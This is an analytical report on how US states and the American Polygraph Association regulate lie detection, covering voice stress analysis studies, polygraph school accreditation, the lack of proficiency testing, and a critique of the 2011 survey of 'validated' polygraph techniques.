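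The Alabama Department of Examiners of Public Accounts surveyed 100 licensees, and 34 replied. Eleven of them named voice stress analysis as the most significant issue facing their profession. One complained that the legislature had changed the law without consulting any board member or examiner. A board member separately named "trying to keep Voice Stress testing out of Alabama" as the board's most significant issue.

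The licensees otherwise supported regulation. Thirty-one of the 34 considered the board necessary to protect the public, and only one thought any of its rules restricted the profession unnecessarily. Those who replied may have felt more strongly than those who did not. Like the Texas examiners' vote in 2020, the answers could reflect concern for the public, a wish to keep out cheaper competitors, or both.

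The Virginia Board for Professional and Occupational Regulation's *Study of the Utility and Validity of Voice Stress Analyzers* (2003) cited estimates that equipping and training one voice stress operator cost about $11,700, compared with $26,100 for a polygraph examiner. Voice stress training took six days instead of eight weeks.

Virginia was studying the matter because it had just passed a temporary law that allowed the head of its licensing department to approve voice devices for licensed examiners. The law did not let police departments use them on job applicants or on officers under internal investigation. Illinois also bars voice stress analysis in job screening and internal investigations. Allowing the device for suspects but not for police officers suggests that legislators did not fully trust it.

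Under the Code of Virginia's *Licenses* (2026), Virginia now requires a license for polygraph examiners and for people who operate "any other detection device". The state therefore has authority over operators of rival devices, whereas Alabama's board has to argue that its law still covers those operators.

### How well voice stress analysis works

Polygraph examiners have good reason for their low opinion of voice stress analysis. In the best-known field study, *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (2007), Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues tested two popular programs on arrestees in an Oklahoma county jail. They asked the arrestees about recent drug use and compared the programs' analysis of the answers with urine tests.

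The study's main strength is that it used urine tests to check each answer separately. Many field studies of lie detection rely on confessions to establish who lied, but people may confess because they failed the lie detection test.

The National Institute of Justice (2008), which funded the study, reported that the programs identified an average of only 15 percent of the arrestees who lied, in a sample of 319 that also included truthful people. It concluded that the programs were no better than chance at detecting deception about recent drug use.

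Liars may have shown less stress in a research interview about drugs than they would in a police interrogation, which is more frightening, so the 15 percent figure may not apply everywhere. But this possibility is not evidence that voice stress analysis programs work better when the stakes are higher.

In 1979 Virginia's House of Delegates asked the state's Department of Commerce whether to license voice stress examiners. The State Police taped real polygraph examinations, mostly of criminal suspects, for the department's report, *Feasibility and Desirability of Licensure of Audio Stress Examiners* (1981). Three analysts independently judged PSE charts of the tapes. One worked for the PSE's manufacturer, which had trained and certified the other two, both department employees.

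Each analyst could judge a person truthful or deceptive, or call the result inconclusive. Any two analysts agreed in only 32 to 42 percent of cases, depending on the pair. Random guessing among three answers would produce agreement about a third of the time. When two trained analysts disagree about what a chart means, at most one of them can be right. The department recommended that the state not license the analysts.

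Supporters of voice stress analysis mostly cited results from practice. The Virginia board's 2003 study quoted a police sergeant in British Columbia who reported 100 percent accuracy in 35 tests, all confirmed by investigation or confession. The board questioned whether this kind of confirmation shows that the method is valid. The same doubt applies when polygraph examiners cite the confessions they obtain. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis*, the programs in the Oklahoma study detected few lies, but the mere presence of a program may have deterred false answers.

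On this evidence, a state has a sound reason to keep police from relying on voice stress analysis. Alabama's equipment rule did this for many years, which benefited people who might have failed a nearly worthless test.

### Why a rival's failure does not validate the polygraph

Licensing requirements and device exclusions do not make the polygraph accurate. A method that catches 40 percent of liars would be better than one that catches 15 percent, provided it does not accuse many more truthful people, but it would still miss most liars. One Alabama licensee contrasted a 26 percent accuracy rate for voice stress analysis with 93 percent for a proper polygraph examination. The polygraph figure needs its own evidence, even if the voice stress figure is right.

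Virginia's study also shows how a license can be used in place of such evidence. Besides comparing the voice analysts with each other, the researchers compared their verdicts with those of the State Police polygraph examiners and found no significant relationship. To treat this as a failure of the PSE, they had to assume that the polygraph was right. The department's stated reason was that the General Assembly had licensed polygraph examiners and the use of the machine, and "therefore, the polygraph process is assumed to be reliable in detecting deception".

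That assumption could have misled the researchers. Suppose that 50 of 100 suspects lied, that a voice device classified all 100 correctly, and that the polygraph's verdicts were no more accurate than coin flips. The two methods would agree in about 50 cases, the number expected by chance. Researchers who used the polygraph as their standard would then reject the voice device, even though it made no errors, and keep the polygraph.

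The PSE's analysts could not agree with each other, so the device was almost certainly imperfect, whether or not the polygraph works. Neither the comparison with the polygraph nor the license could show which method was at fault. To find out, researchers would have had to check the polygraph's results against evidence independent of both devices, such as the urine tests in Oklahoma.

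## How polygraph schools are accredited

Alabama and Vermont both require license applicants to complete an approved polygraph course. The American Polygraph Association is the main accreditor of these courses and judges schools by its own standards. In March 2022 its *APA Magazine* listed 23 accredited programs, 11 of them in the United States. Some were run by private companies and others by public bodies such as the Michigan State Police and South Korea's Supreme Prosecutors' Office.

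Polygraph training is short. A typical basic course, listed in the American Association of Police Polygraphists' *Continuing Education Training*, took 400 hours over ten weeks at the Marston Polygraph Academy in California in late 2023 and cost $4,995. According to the listing, the course prepares students to conduct "valid and reliable" examinations.

### Application and requirements

The American Polygraph Association's *Manual for Polygraph School Inspections* (1983) set out the process. A school applied, declared that it intended to comply with the standards and agreed to an inspection. An inspector certified by the Association evaluated the faculty, curriculum, internship program and facilities, and interviewed students. The inspector's report went to a regional director, then to the Committee on Standards and Ethics and the Association's board of directors.

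An Education Accreditation Committee now oversees accreditation and updates its manual every year. James McCloughan, a board member who served on the committee, said in the 2022 magazine that the accredited schools vet proposed changes before the board considers them. He also said that many of the best suggestions came from recent graduates. It makes sense to consult the schools because they know which requirements are practical, but they also have a reason to oppose any requirement that might embarrass them, such as a published count of their graduates' errors.

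The American Polygraph Association's *Policies and Acts* page offers model policies for download on subjects as specific as relationship testing, but it does not include the accreditation manual, so a police chief cannot use the page to check what accreditation requires.

ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Minimum Basic Education and Training of Individuals* (2005) is a fairly detailed description of what schools had to provide at that time. ASTM, a private organization that publishes technical standards, has since replaced or withdrawn it. The guide relied heavily on the Association's judgment. For example, anyone who had trained at a school with the Association's full accreditation before 1998 automatically met the guide's training standard.

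| Subject | Minimum in the 2005 guide |
|---|---|
| Classroom time | 320 hours, normally over ten weeks, with 90 percent attendance |
| Practice | Enough instrument time for 90 minutes of recording, and one complete test on video or audio |
| Equipment | One polygraph for every three students |
| Instructors in the main subjects | A bachelor's degree, a basic polygraph course, three years as an examiner and 200 examinations of the type taught |
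| Library | Three years of the Association's journal, and published research on validity and reliability |
| Records | A permanent transcript covering written examinations, internship and practical skills |

The guide also covered heating, lighting and access to the classroom. It allowed some experienced instructors to teach without a degree if the Association had already approved them.

Ninety minutes of recording is very little practice in a course of 320 hours. If each chart takes about five minutes, a school could meet the minimum by having each student record 18 charts, or six examinations of three charts each. Students probably spend much longer on interviews and on reading other people's charts, and many go on to an internship.

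### Inspection, renewal and withdrawal

The American Polygraph Association's *For Prospective Members* page describes school inspections as regular and rigorous. But Hector Ruiz, who owns a large polygraph business in Dallas, wrote in the Association's magazine in 2022 that he had been the only active inspector since the start of the pandemic. He inspected schools virtually until December 2021, when he began traveling again. His schedule for the three weeks from mid-March 2022 included schools in Georgia, California, Egypt and Mexico City.

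Ruiz may have exaggerated. Desiree Hurd, a Maine police detective, wrote in the same issue that she had been visiting numerous schools as an inspector, though she did not say when. Ruiz and Hurd were both volunteers, and both had reason to emphasize their service because they were running for the board.

Describing the work from the inspector's side, Hurd acknowledged that schools might find inspections intrusive but denied that inspectors were out to find fault. She wrote that their purpose was to make sure students received accurate, up-to-date information, and that one could "easily drown in all the paperwork". Such inspections can uncover an unqualified instructor or an outdated syllabus, both of which would harm students.

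Accreditation can lapse, and the American Polygraph Association's *APA Accredited Polygraph Training Programs* page advises prospective students to confirm with the national office that a course will be accredited when they plan to attend. The rules for withdrawal are clearer for a separate 40-hour course on testing convicted sex offenders. Under the association's *PCSOT Committee Operational Policy* (2022), the board can suspend or revoke recognition of a program, and board members who teach the course must sometimes stay out of decisions about it.

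Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field. In 2022 the people who set the Association's standards included some whose own schools had to meet them. Don Krapohl, the president-elect, directed an accredited school in Britain, and another board member was co-director of a school. The PEAK Credibility Assessment Training Center, an accredited school in Florida, was a subsidiary of the polygraph manufacturer Lafayette Instrument Company. None of this shows that the board treated any school too leniently.

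### Whether any step measures accuracy

The Office of Justice Programs' summary of the 1983 inspection procedure includes no measure of how often graduates correctly classified people whose truthfulness was known, and ASTM's requirements did not include one either. The Association's public description of today's inspections is about the curriculum, which should teach "the most current, fundamental polygraph techniques".

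A school could have met all the requirements in the 2005 guide without measuring its students' accuracy. Instructors could choose to measure it by staging thefts for practice and grading students on whether they identified the thief, and the result might appear on the transcript under "practical skills".

Outside school accreditation, the American Polygraph Association's 2022 standards require published accuracy studies for the test formats that examiners use. Those studies measure how accurate a format was when the participating examiners used it, and its accuracy may differ for a new graduate.

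Some graduates may understand the test poorly. J. Patrick O'Burke, who directed an accredited school in San Antonio, wrote in the 2022 magazine that many examiners probably struggle to understand what makes a polygraph test work. Erika Thiel, a board member, told examiners who believed they had never made an error that they were simply unaware of their errors. She said every examiner had failed a truthful person or passed a liar.

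The Association would not learn much about these errors from complaints. Its ethics committee investigates violations of its bylaws, code of ethics and standards of practice. The committee's chairman said in 2022 that it does not investigate "outcome disputes", which would include a complaint that an examiner followed the procedure but reached the wrong verdict.

### Who relies on accreditation, and who checks the accreditor

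The American Polygraph Association itself relies on school accreditation when it admits members. Under its *APA Antitrust Compliance Program*, even associate members must have graduated from a program that substantially met the accreditation standards at the time. The Association's 2023 standards of practice define a polygraph examiner as someone who meets the training and education requirements in its bylaws. An accredited school therefore sells access to a professional body as well as knowledge. The Marston Polygraph Academy (2017) described its mission as teaching the profession according to the Association's standards.

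Public authorities also use the credential. Colorado requires a diploma from an accredited school for full approval to test convicted sex offenders. The Texas Department of Public Safety opened a police polygraph school in 1995 and advertised accreditation from the Association, the state's police standards commission and the state polygraph board. These three accreditations would count as independent endorsements of polygraph testing only to the extent that each body investigated something the others had not. A board that judged courses by the Association's standards would add little new evidence.

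Ronald Furgerson, an FBI agent, wrote *Evaluating Investigative Polygraph Results* (1989) to help police managers decide how much weight to give an examiner's opinion. He called the quality of the examiner's training a key factor, and cited a reputable school or a course accredited by the Association as signs of it. This is sensible advice for choosing between two examiners, but it does not help a manager decide how far to trust either of them.

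The Association in turn belongs to the Association of Specialized and Professional Accreditors (ASPA), whose members accredit particular kinds of professional training. ASPA's *Credibility Assessment* (2024) lists the polygraph association's address, its contact person and a link to its accredited programs. The entry includes no claim about the accuracy of the polygraph.

ASPA expects its members to follow a code of good practice that covers how accreditors behave, including whether they act with integrity, respect schools' independence and send qualified people on visits. An accreditor could meet all of these expectations even if the method its schools teach were unproven.

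The American Polygraph Association is not on the US Department of Education's list of recognized accreditors. The list does include the American Psychological Association, which has the same initials and accredits training programs for psychologists.

The Department normally recognizes an accreditor only if schools or programs need its accreditation to take part in a federal program, such as student aid. An accreditor without that role has little reason to apply, so the polygraph association's lack of recognition does not mean the Department judged it to be a poor accreditor.

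Recognition would not settle the dispute over the polygraph either. The Department checks whether an accreditor has adequate standards for areas such as curriculum, faculty and student achievement, which can include graduation and job placement rates. It does not itself test whether the methods the schools teach work. For example, it recognizes an accreditor of acupuncture schools, although researchers still dispute whether acupuncture works for many of the conditions it is used to treat.

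### The federal school

The federal government trains its own examiners at the National Center for Credibility Assessment at Fort Jackson, South Carolina, which admits only students from government and law enforcement. The school was formerly called the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. By 2008, when it issued its *Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Program and Continuing Education Catalog*, it had become the Defense Academy for Credibility Assessment, and it later took its present name.

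Federal training lasts longer than most private courses. The Department of Energy's rule, *Training requirements for polygraph examiners* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an initial course of at least thirteen weeks that follows the federal school's standards. Examiners must then complete at least 40 hours of further training a year, and the Department accepts American Polygraph Association courses toward that total.

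The Association, a private body, also included the federal school on its 2022 list of accredited programs. The school probably needs this accreditation less than a private school does, because the Department of Energy's rule refers directly to the federal school's standards. The Association gains more than the school does, because its list includes the school that trains examiners for the FBI and other agencies.

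Graduates also move between the two systems. Thomas Morgan, a candidate for the Association's board in 2022, graduated from the federal school in 2011 and retired from federal law enforcement two years later. He then opened a private practice and got licenses in Texas, Mississippi, Alabama and Virginia. Another candidate, Darryl Starks, had graduated from the federal school in 1998 and had already served as the Association's president.

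Federal agencies review their examiners' work more closely than many private employers do. The *Federal Polygraph Handbook* (2006) has a chapter on quality control and another on a separate process for checking whether agencies' programs follow federal standards. According to the handbook, quality control contributes "ultimately" to the validity of the polygraph. Furgerson was more cautious about a common form of quality control, in which senior examiners read the charts without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. He thought these reviews made results more consistent and ensured that examiners followed procedure, but did not "assure the examination's scientific validity". He was right, because two readers who apply the same scoring rules can make the same mistake.

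### How clinical laboratories and fingerprint examiners are tested

Other fields check practitioners against known answers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, after news reports that overworked laboratories had missed signs of cancer in Pap smears. Regulations under the law require most US laboratories that perform moderately or highly complex tests on patients to take regular proficiency tests.

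An approved outside organization typically sends a laboratory five samples for each regulated substance three times a year. Staff must analyze them the same way as patients' samples and may not compare results with another laboratory before the deadline. The laboratory must get at least 80 percent of its answers right for most substances. It must get 100 percent right for blood group typing, because a mistake there can kill a patient who receives a transfusion.

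If a laboratory fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, the government may order staff training or stop the laboratory from performing that test. It can also cut off Medicare payments for the test. A laboratory that deliberately sends its samples elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate.

People who read Pap smears must also pass individual tests, which makes this part of the system the closest parallel to polygraph examiners. Each year they examine ten slides with known diagnoses and must score at least 90 percent. Anyone who mistakes a cancer for a normal sample fails. After a second failure, the person needs further training and the laboratory must have someone recheck their slides. After a third, they must stop examining slides until they complete more training and pass a new test.

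Staff know which samples are tests and may take extra care with them. The official answer can rest on agreement among expert laboratories, which could all be wrong in the same way. Even so, a laboratory that often gets the wrong answer has a good chance of being caught and facing consequences, even if no patient discovers the mistake.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues ran a similar test on fingerprint examiners in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, knowing which pairs came from the same finger. The examiners wrongly matched prints from different people in 0.1 percent of the comparisons where a false match was possible. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5 percent of the pairs from the same finger. Five examiners made false matches, while 85 percent wrongly ruled out a match at least once.

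PCAST, a group of presidential science advisers, used this study in its 2016 report, along with a smaller one by the Miami-Dade police that had found many more false matches. Allowing for chance, PCAST calculated that the true rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the first study and 1 in 18 based on the second. Clerical mistakes may explain much of the difference. PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was a valid method, but that its error rate was probably higher than many jurors would expect.

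These were research studies of volunteers, and no one's accreditation depended on passing them. Accredited forensic laboratories must take part in proficiency testing, but PCAST criticized the usual tests as unrepresentative of real casework. The president of the leading American supplier of these tests had said publicly that the forensic community preferred easy ones. The value of requiring laboratories to count errors therefore depends on the quality of the test.

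### Why polygraph schools do not count errors

Polygraph examiners can't be tested in real investigations the way a laboratory can be tested with a sample containing a known amount of glucose, because nobody can prepare a suspect who is known to be lying. Examiners often never learn whether their verdicts were right. In the late 1980s, between 50 and 60 percent of the FBI's examinations indicated deception, and about 60 percent of the people who failed then confessed or admitted withholding or falsifying information. Most of the other deceptive verdicts went unconfirmed, as did almost all the truthful ones. On these figures, the Bureau obtained some confirmation in only about a third of its examinations.

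That third is also a misleading sample. Suppose an examiner fails 40 liars and 10 truthful people. Twenty of the liars confess, and none of the truthful people do. The examiner now has 20 confirmed successes and no confirmed errors, although a fifth of the people who failed were telling the truth. A school that graded its graduates on confirmed cases would have the same problem.

Mock crimes would avoid this problem. An instructor could randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to take money from a desk and tell all the volunteers to deny taking it. Students who did not know the assignments would then examine the volunteers, and the school would count errors separately for thieves and innocent people. This would test the whole examination, including the interview and the choice of comparison questions.

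Schools could test chart reading more cheaply with recordings from earlier experiments. With 20 recordings, half of them from liars, a student who guessed would get at least 15 right only about 2 percent of the time. A student who could judge 85 percent of such recordings correctly would reach that score about 93 percent of the time. Twenty recordings would therefore identify most students who were no better than chance, but would not be enough to rank the competent ones.

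The main objection to mock crimes is that little is at stake. A volunteer who fails may lose a small reward, whereas a suspect may go to prison. Fear could make real liars react more strongly, making them easier to catch, but it could also make more innocent people fail. A good score on a staged theft therefore would not show that a graduate is accurate in police work. A poor score would still be informative, because there is no reason to expect a student who cannot identify thieves under controlled conditions to do better in the field.

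Mistakes in polygraph testing are also harder to trace than mistakes in a laboratory. If a laboratory misreports the glucose in a sample that other laboratories can measure correctly, its staff or equipment is usually at fault. When a polygraph student fails an innocent volunteer, the student may have made a mistake, or the volunteer may really have reacted as a liar should in theory. A school could partly separate these causes by giving the same recordings to the whole class. A student who misjudges a volunteer whom everyone else judges correctly probably needs more training, but if nearly everyone misjudges the same volunteer, more training in the same scoring rules is unlikely to help.

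Proficiency tests would therefore produce evidence about the polygraph as well as the students. This may partly explain why accredited schools have not asked for them, although cost and habit could also explain it. Federal law requires clinical laboratories to take such tests, but no comparable federal law applies to polygraph schools. The schools also help to vet the standards by which the Association judges them.

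## Standard test formats and the rule for calling one validated

Accredited polygraph schools do not have to count their graduates' errors. However, since January 2012 the American Polygraph Association has required its members to use validated techniques, its term for test formats whose published studies meet an accuracy rule.

The Association adopted this requirement in 2007. In March 2011 its president appointed a committee of six to find out which formats qualified. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, reported the results late that year. Pamela Shaw, a committee member who had by then become president, wrote in her introduction that examiners needed the survey because some of them may never have learned at polygraph school which methods had scientific support.

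### What a format fixes

A format sets the kind, number and order of the questions. The committee traced most modern formats to either the examiner John Reid's method of 1947 or one that fellow examiner Cleve Backster published in 1963. Formats derived from Backster's method usually contain two or three relevant questions about a single act, such as a theft. Those derived from Reid's cover several matters, which may be different roles in one crime or, in job screening, unrelated subjects such as theft and drug use.

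Some standard formats allow considerable variation. ASTM's *Standard Terminology Relating to Forensic Psychophysiology* (2017) defines the Air Force Modified General Question Test as having "flexible question orderings and numbers of relevant questions". Examiners can use two, three or four relevant questions. The test also has two versions, whose differences are based on assumptions that nobody has thoroughly studied.

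Many formats include questions that the examiner doesn't score. One asks whether the examinee intends to answer truthfully about the matter at issue, and another is meant to reveal worries about something else. According to Gougler and colleagues, studies have shown that neither works as intended. The only special question type they found support for is the comparison question, which generally draws stronger reactions from truthful people than the relevant questions do.

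Examiners typically record at least three charts. Under the American Polygraph Association's (APA) 2023 standards, they may record measures beyond the required ones but may not base a verdict on them without published and replicated research. The *APA Standard for Polygraph Instrumentation* (2023) also requires software to support question templates for validated techniques. Polygraph manufacturers developed the minimum requirements for recording skin conductance, and the APA lists three companies that meet them.

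### Scoring the same charts in two ways

The Association treats a question format and its scoring method as a single technique, because different scoring methods can produce different verdicts from the same charts. Suppose the shop employee from the earlier example takes the Federal You-Phase test, which has two relevant questions about one act. The examiner asks "Did you take the money from the safe?" and "Did you take any of the missing $2,000?" and records three charts. The examiner then applies seven-position scoring, the −3 to +3 scale described earlier, on which negative scores point to deception.

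| Measure | Question 1, chart 1 | Question 1, chart 2 | Question 1, chart 3 | Question 2, chart 1 | Question 2, chart 2 | Question 2, chart 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Skin conductance | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for the first question add up to −4 and those for the second to −1, for a total of −5. If the cutoffs are −4 and +4, the verdict is "deception indicated". (Actual federal rules also consider each question's subtotal, which this example leaves out.)

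A second examiner scores the same charts with a three-position system, which allows only −1, 0 and +1. Each of the two scores of −2 becomes −1, the total becomes −3, and the result is inconclusive.

The committee found that three-position scoring was about as accurate as seven-position scoring when it produced a verdict, but too many of its results were inconclusive to meet the Association's rule. Examiners may still start with it if they rescore inconclusive charts using a method that meets the rule.

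Cutoffs matter just as much, and most scoring methods use traditional ones that, according to Gougler and colleagues, were chosen "hypothetically or arbitrarily". A newer approach compares a person's total score with the totals of people researchers believe were lying or telling the truth. For two-question tests with federal seven-position scoring, *Reference Distributions for CQTs* (2015) gives average totals of −7 for guilty people and +5 for innocent people, each with a standard deviation of 5. If innocent people's totals follow a bell curve, 2 or 3 in 100 would score −5 or lower.

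The chance that the employee is innocent also depends on how strong the case was before the test and on whether the people in the studies resemble the employee, so it isn't necessarily 2 or 3 percent.

### The accuracy rule

Section 1.1.7.3 of the American Polygraph Association's 2023 standards sets a different minimum for each use of the test. All four uses require at least two published studies, an original and a replication.

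| Use | Minimum accuracy | Limit on inconclusive results |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentiary: the parties agree to use the result in court | 90 percent | 20 percent |
| Paired: two people who contradict each other each take a test | 86 percent | 20 percent |
| Investigative: the result assists an investigation | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Screening: no known incident or allegation | Significantly above chance | None stated |

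Accuracy here is the average of two rates, the share of liars whom examiners judge correctly and the share of truthful people whom they judge correctly. Both rates exclude inconclusive results.

Paired testing has a lower minimum accuracy than evidentiary testing because the two results can be checked against each other. Suppose one of two witnesses must be lying, and they are tested by separate examiners who don't know each other's results and are each right 86 percent of the time. If the examiners' errors are independent, both will be right in about 74 percent of disputes and both wrong in about 2 percent. So when one witness passes and the other fails, the results are correct about 97 percent of the time. In the other 24 percent of disputes, both witnesses pass or both fail, and the tests don't show which one is lying.

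The screening rule is far weaker. Suppose a researcher tests 50 liars and 50 truthful people. Guessing would get 59 or more of them right less than 5 percent of the time, so a format that gets 59 right passes a one-sided significance test at the 5 percent level. With 500 people in each group, 527 correct verdicts out of 1,000 are enough. Larger studies make it easier for a barely useful test to pass, and the rule doesn't specify a sample size or a significance level.

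Under the standards, examiners should also use screening formats in "successive hurdles", meaning that anyone who does not pass takes a further test by a validated method. This helps truthful people who fail the first test but does not catch liars who pass it. If the test that classified 527 people correctly made errors equally often in both groups, about 236 of the 500 liars would pass and face no further test.

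The screening formats agencies use did much better than this in published studies. In the Directed Lie Screening Test, for example, the examiner instructs the person to lie when answering the comparison questions. The survey put its accuracy at about 84 to 86 percent, depending on the scoring method. The rule would still allow a much less accurate test to be called validated.

The American Polygraph Association's *Model Policy for Screening Polygraph Examinations in Public Safety Employment* warns that screening accuracy falls as questions become broader and more numerous. For example, if each question had a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging a truthful person, four independent questions would wrongly flag about 19 percent of truthful people.

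The American Polygraph Association originally planned to hold investigative screening tests to the 80 percent minimum. Its board relaxed the rule as the committee was finishing its work, because screening had been little studied and police and security agencies depended on it. The change helped the relevant-irrelevant test, an older format that compares relevant questions with neutral ones. The Association's *Frequently Asked Questions about Validated Techniques and the Meta-Analysis* (2012) listed the US government's version as suitable for screening, although only one published study of the format had met the committee's criteria.

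The same document justified calling such a test valid by saying that, in a scientific sense, any test is valid if it is significantly more accurate than chance. This technical use of the word is defensible, but a police chief who reads "validated" probably expects a test to be right more than 527 times out of 1,000.

Enforcement depends on complaints. A member who uses an unsupported format may receive a letter requesting the research behind it, and serious violations can lead to loss of membership. At first, the Association's president ordered the grievance committee not to act for a year on complaints about the relevant-irrelevant test and two other formats while their supporters completed more studies.

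Members may also use experimental formats, the 2023 standards' term for those that do not meet the rule. They should tell the examinee that the format is experimental, and they may not base a verdict on it alone.

### What the 2011 survey found

For each format, the committee looked for at least two studies that reported accuracy separately for liars and truthful people. The studies also had to use sensors like those used in the field and a published method of questioning and scoring. The committee accepted articles from the Association's journal, *Polygraph*, and other peer-reviewed publications, academic books, and government-funded research. It wrote twice to every accredited school to ask for anything it had missed.

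Thirty-eight studies qualified, and they supported 14 techniques. The committee left out two techniques with implausibly good results and calculated an average accuracy of 86.9 percent for the rest, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 79.8 to 94.0 percent. The accuracy figure excludes inconclusive results, which made up 12.8 percent of the total. In 100 examinations, this would mean about 76 correct verdicts, 11 wrong ones and 13 inconclusive.

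The survey has merits. It gave clients and opposing lawyers a useful reason to ask an examiner which published studies support the format. It also left out some formats with long histories, including the Marcy technique, for which the committee could find no published study, and the Arther technique, for which it found only one adequate study. Its accuracy figure was lower than many earlier claims. Stan Abrams, whose reviews the committee cited, had put polygraph accuracy at 98 percent in 1973 but lowered his estimate to 88 percent by 1989.

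The committee also openly reported problems with the two techniques that had implausible results. One, the Integrated Zone Comparison Technique, belonged to Nate Gordon, the president who had appointed the committee. Its reported accuracy was more than 99 percent, but one supporting study had only 12 participants and had dropped a truthful one who falsely confessed. For the other technique, the Matte Quadri-Track, researchers had initially supplied scores only for cases that the scorers got right.

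The committee found no significant differences in accuracy between the evidentiary, paired and investigative techniques once it excluded the outliers, and called the Association's own categories "arbitrary, not empirically founded, and scientifically meaningless". The Association argued that minimum standards still discourage the use of untested methods, which is reasonable even if the exact percentages are not.

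### Who produced the evidence

Twenty of the 38 studies had at least one committee member as an author. All 20 had been published in *Polygraph* or were about to be, and the journal's editor-in-chief, Donald Krapohl, sat on the committee. Raymond Nelson, the survey's principal investigator, was an author of 18. The committee acknowledged that some techniques would not have qualified without Nelson's work.

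The committee also offered help to developers whose techniques had too few studies, and two studies of Backster's You-Phase technique followed. Nelson wrote one alone and the other with Backster, another committee member and a fourth author.

The committee said in its defense that Nelson had no financial or personal interest in any of the techniques and had not conducted or scored any of the examinations. It saw no pattern of favoritism in his studies, and its members had decided together which studies to include. These are fair points against a charge of dishonesty, but they do not make up for the shortage of independent researchers, who would have had less reason to hope the field's formats worked.

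Developers cared about such lists. After Krapohl published an earlier one in 2006, the American Polygraph Association (2007) printed critical replies by Gordon and by James Matte, who developed the Quadri-Track, along with Krapohl's rejoinder to them and to Backster. The 2011 list included techniques by Gordon, Matte and Backster.

Several studies used Monte Carlo methods, in which a computer generates cases from statistical assumptions instead of testing people. At least 500 of the survey's 3,723 "examinations" were simulated this way. A simulation can show how a scoring rule behaves if liars and truthful people produce certain scores, but it cannot show whether real people produce those scores.

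The Federal You-Phase test reached the highest grade, evidentiary, partly because of its results under a newer scoring method, the Empirical Scoring System. Its average accuracy with that method was 90.4 percent, just above the 90 percent minimum. The evidence was 22 real examinations, scored by ten people, and a simulation of 100 more. The confidence interval ran from 84.1 to 96.6 percent, so this evidence could not establish that the test's true accuracy was above 90 percent.

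The American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph Validity Research* page describes the survey as a review of "all of the peer-reviewed publications" that reflected field practice and met the standards. But the journal *Polygraph* did not begin expert peer review until 2003, and the survey also accepted the journal's earlier articles.

### What the average leaves out

The committee left out techniques that failed the accuracy rule and averaged the rest. It compared this to leaving the gas-guzzlers of the 1960s and 1970s out of an estimate of modern cars' fuel economy. The comparison works if the excluded formats really are worse and examiners have stopped using them. But chance also affects which formats pass. If ten formats were all 78 percent accurate, some would score above 80 percent in small studies by luck, and an average of only those formats would be too high.

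Leaving out inconclusive results has a larger effect, especially for truthful people. The Air Force test with seven-position scoring qualified for investigative use with an average accuracy of 81.7 percent, excluding inconclusive results. By the survey's figures, 100 truthful people would receive about 54 correct verdicts, 20 false accusations and 26 inconclusive results. For 100 liars, there would be about 78 correct verdicts, 8 false clearances and 14 inconclusive results. The test would therefore give correct verdicts for about 132 of the 200 people, or 66 percent.

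The 20 percent limit on inconclusive results did not prevent this, because it too applies to an average. The test's rates of 26 percent for truthful people and 14 percent for liars averaged just under 20 percent.

An inconclusive result is better than a wrong one, and examiners deserve some credit for admitting uncertainty. But anyone who needs an answer should know how often the test gives one. An employer may also treat a truthful job applicant's inconclusive result much like a failure.

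### Laboratory studies and confessions

Some of the survey's studies used mock crimes, and because the stakes were low, it is uncertain how well the results apply to real suspects. One study of the Air Force test, for example, used a mock roadside bombing with 69 participants. The committee gave laboratory and field studies equal weight and did not analyze them separately, noting that the National Research Council had found no significant difference between their results.

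A later meta-analysis by Charles Honts and two coauthors, one of whom worked for the polygraph manufacturer Converus, found that results improved as examinees' motivation increased. This suggests that low-stakes experiments may underestimate accuracy in the field. The analysis covered 138 datasets on the comparison question test and reported an effect size of 0.69 with inconclusive results included. The effect size measures how strongly verdicts were related to the truth, not the percentage of verdicts that were correct.

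Field studies test real suspects, but relying on confessions to check the results can make even a worthless test look perfect. Suppose police have two suspects in each of 80 thefts, one of whom is the thief. The examiner tests them one at a time in random order, decides each verdict by tossing a coin and stops when someone fails. Thieves who fail always confess, and innocent people never do.

In 40 cases the thief goes first, and 20 of these thieves fail and confess. In the other 40 an innocent suspect goes first. Twenty of these suspects pass, and in ten of those cases the thief then fails and confesses. The 30 confessions confirm that 30 thieves lied and that ten people who passed were innocent, so all 40 of these verdicts are correct.

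Nobody confesses in the remaining 50 cases, which contain all of the examiner's mistakes. A researcher who used only cases with confessions would exclude them and report that the coin was 100 percent accurate.

The same kind of selection affects real studies, even though real examiners do not toss coins and some innocent people confess. Having new scorers read the charts without knowing the original verdict does not fully solve the problem. If the first examiner questioned only people whose charts looked deceptive, the confirmed liars' charts will tend to look deceptive to the new scorers too.

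The committee understood this problem and generally required evidence of guilt or innocence independent of the polygraph result, but it made an exception for a study of the Quadri-Track technique that relied entirely on confessions. That study covered 140 examinations by one examiner and reported 100 percent accuracy. Gougler and colleagues noted that developers and enthusiastic users of lie-detection methods had reported nearly perfect results for a century, and that later research either failed to match those results or was never done.

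### Changes since 2011

The American Polygraph Association's *Research Standards for APA Publications* (2011) addressed several of these weaknesses. Lead researchers may no longer serve as participants in their own studies. They must disclose financial interests, make their data available and report inconclusive results separately for liars and truthful people. The board approved these rules in the same month that the president appointed the survey committee. The committee did not apply the ban on lead researchers serving as participants to older studies.

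In 2011 the committee worried that a simplistic reading of the accuracy rule would let anybody qualify a technique by twice publishing claims of near-perfect accuracy in their own books. The American Polygraph Association's 2023 standards make this harder by requiring supporting studies to follow the research standards. Those standards do not require peer review, but researchers must say when a publication has not been peer reviewed. The association's *Model policy for algorithm use in evidentiary polygraph examinations* is stricter and calls for at least two validation studies in a peer-reviewed journal.

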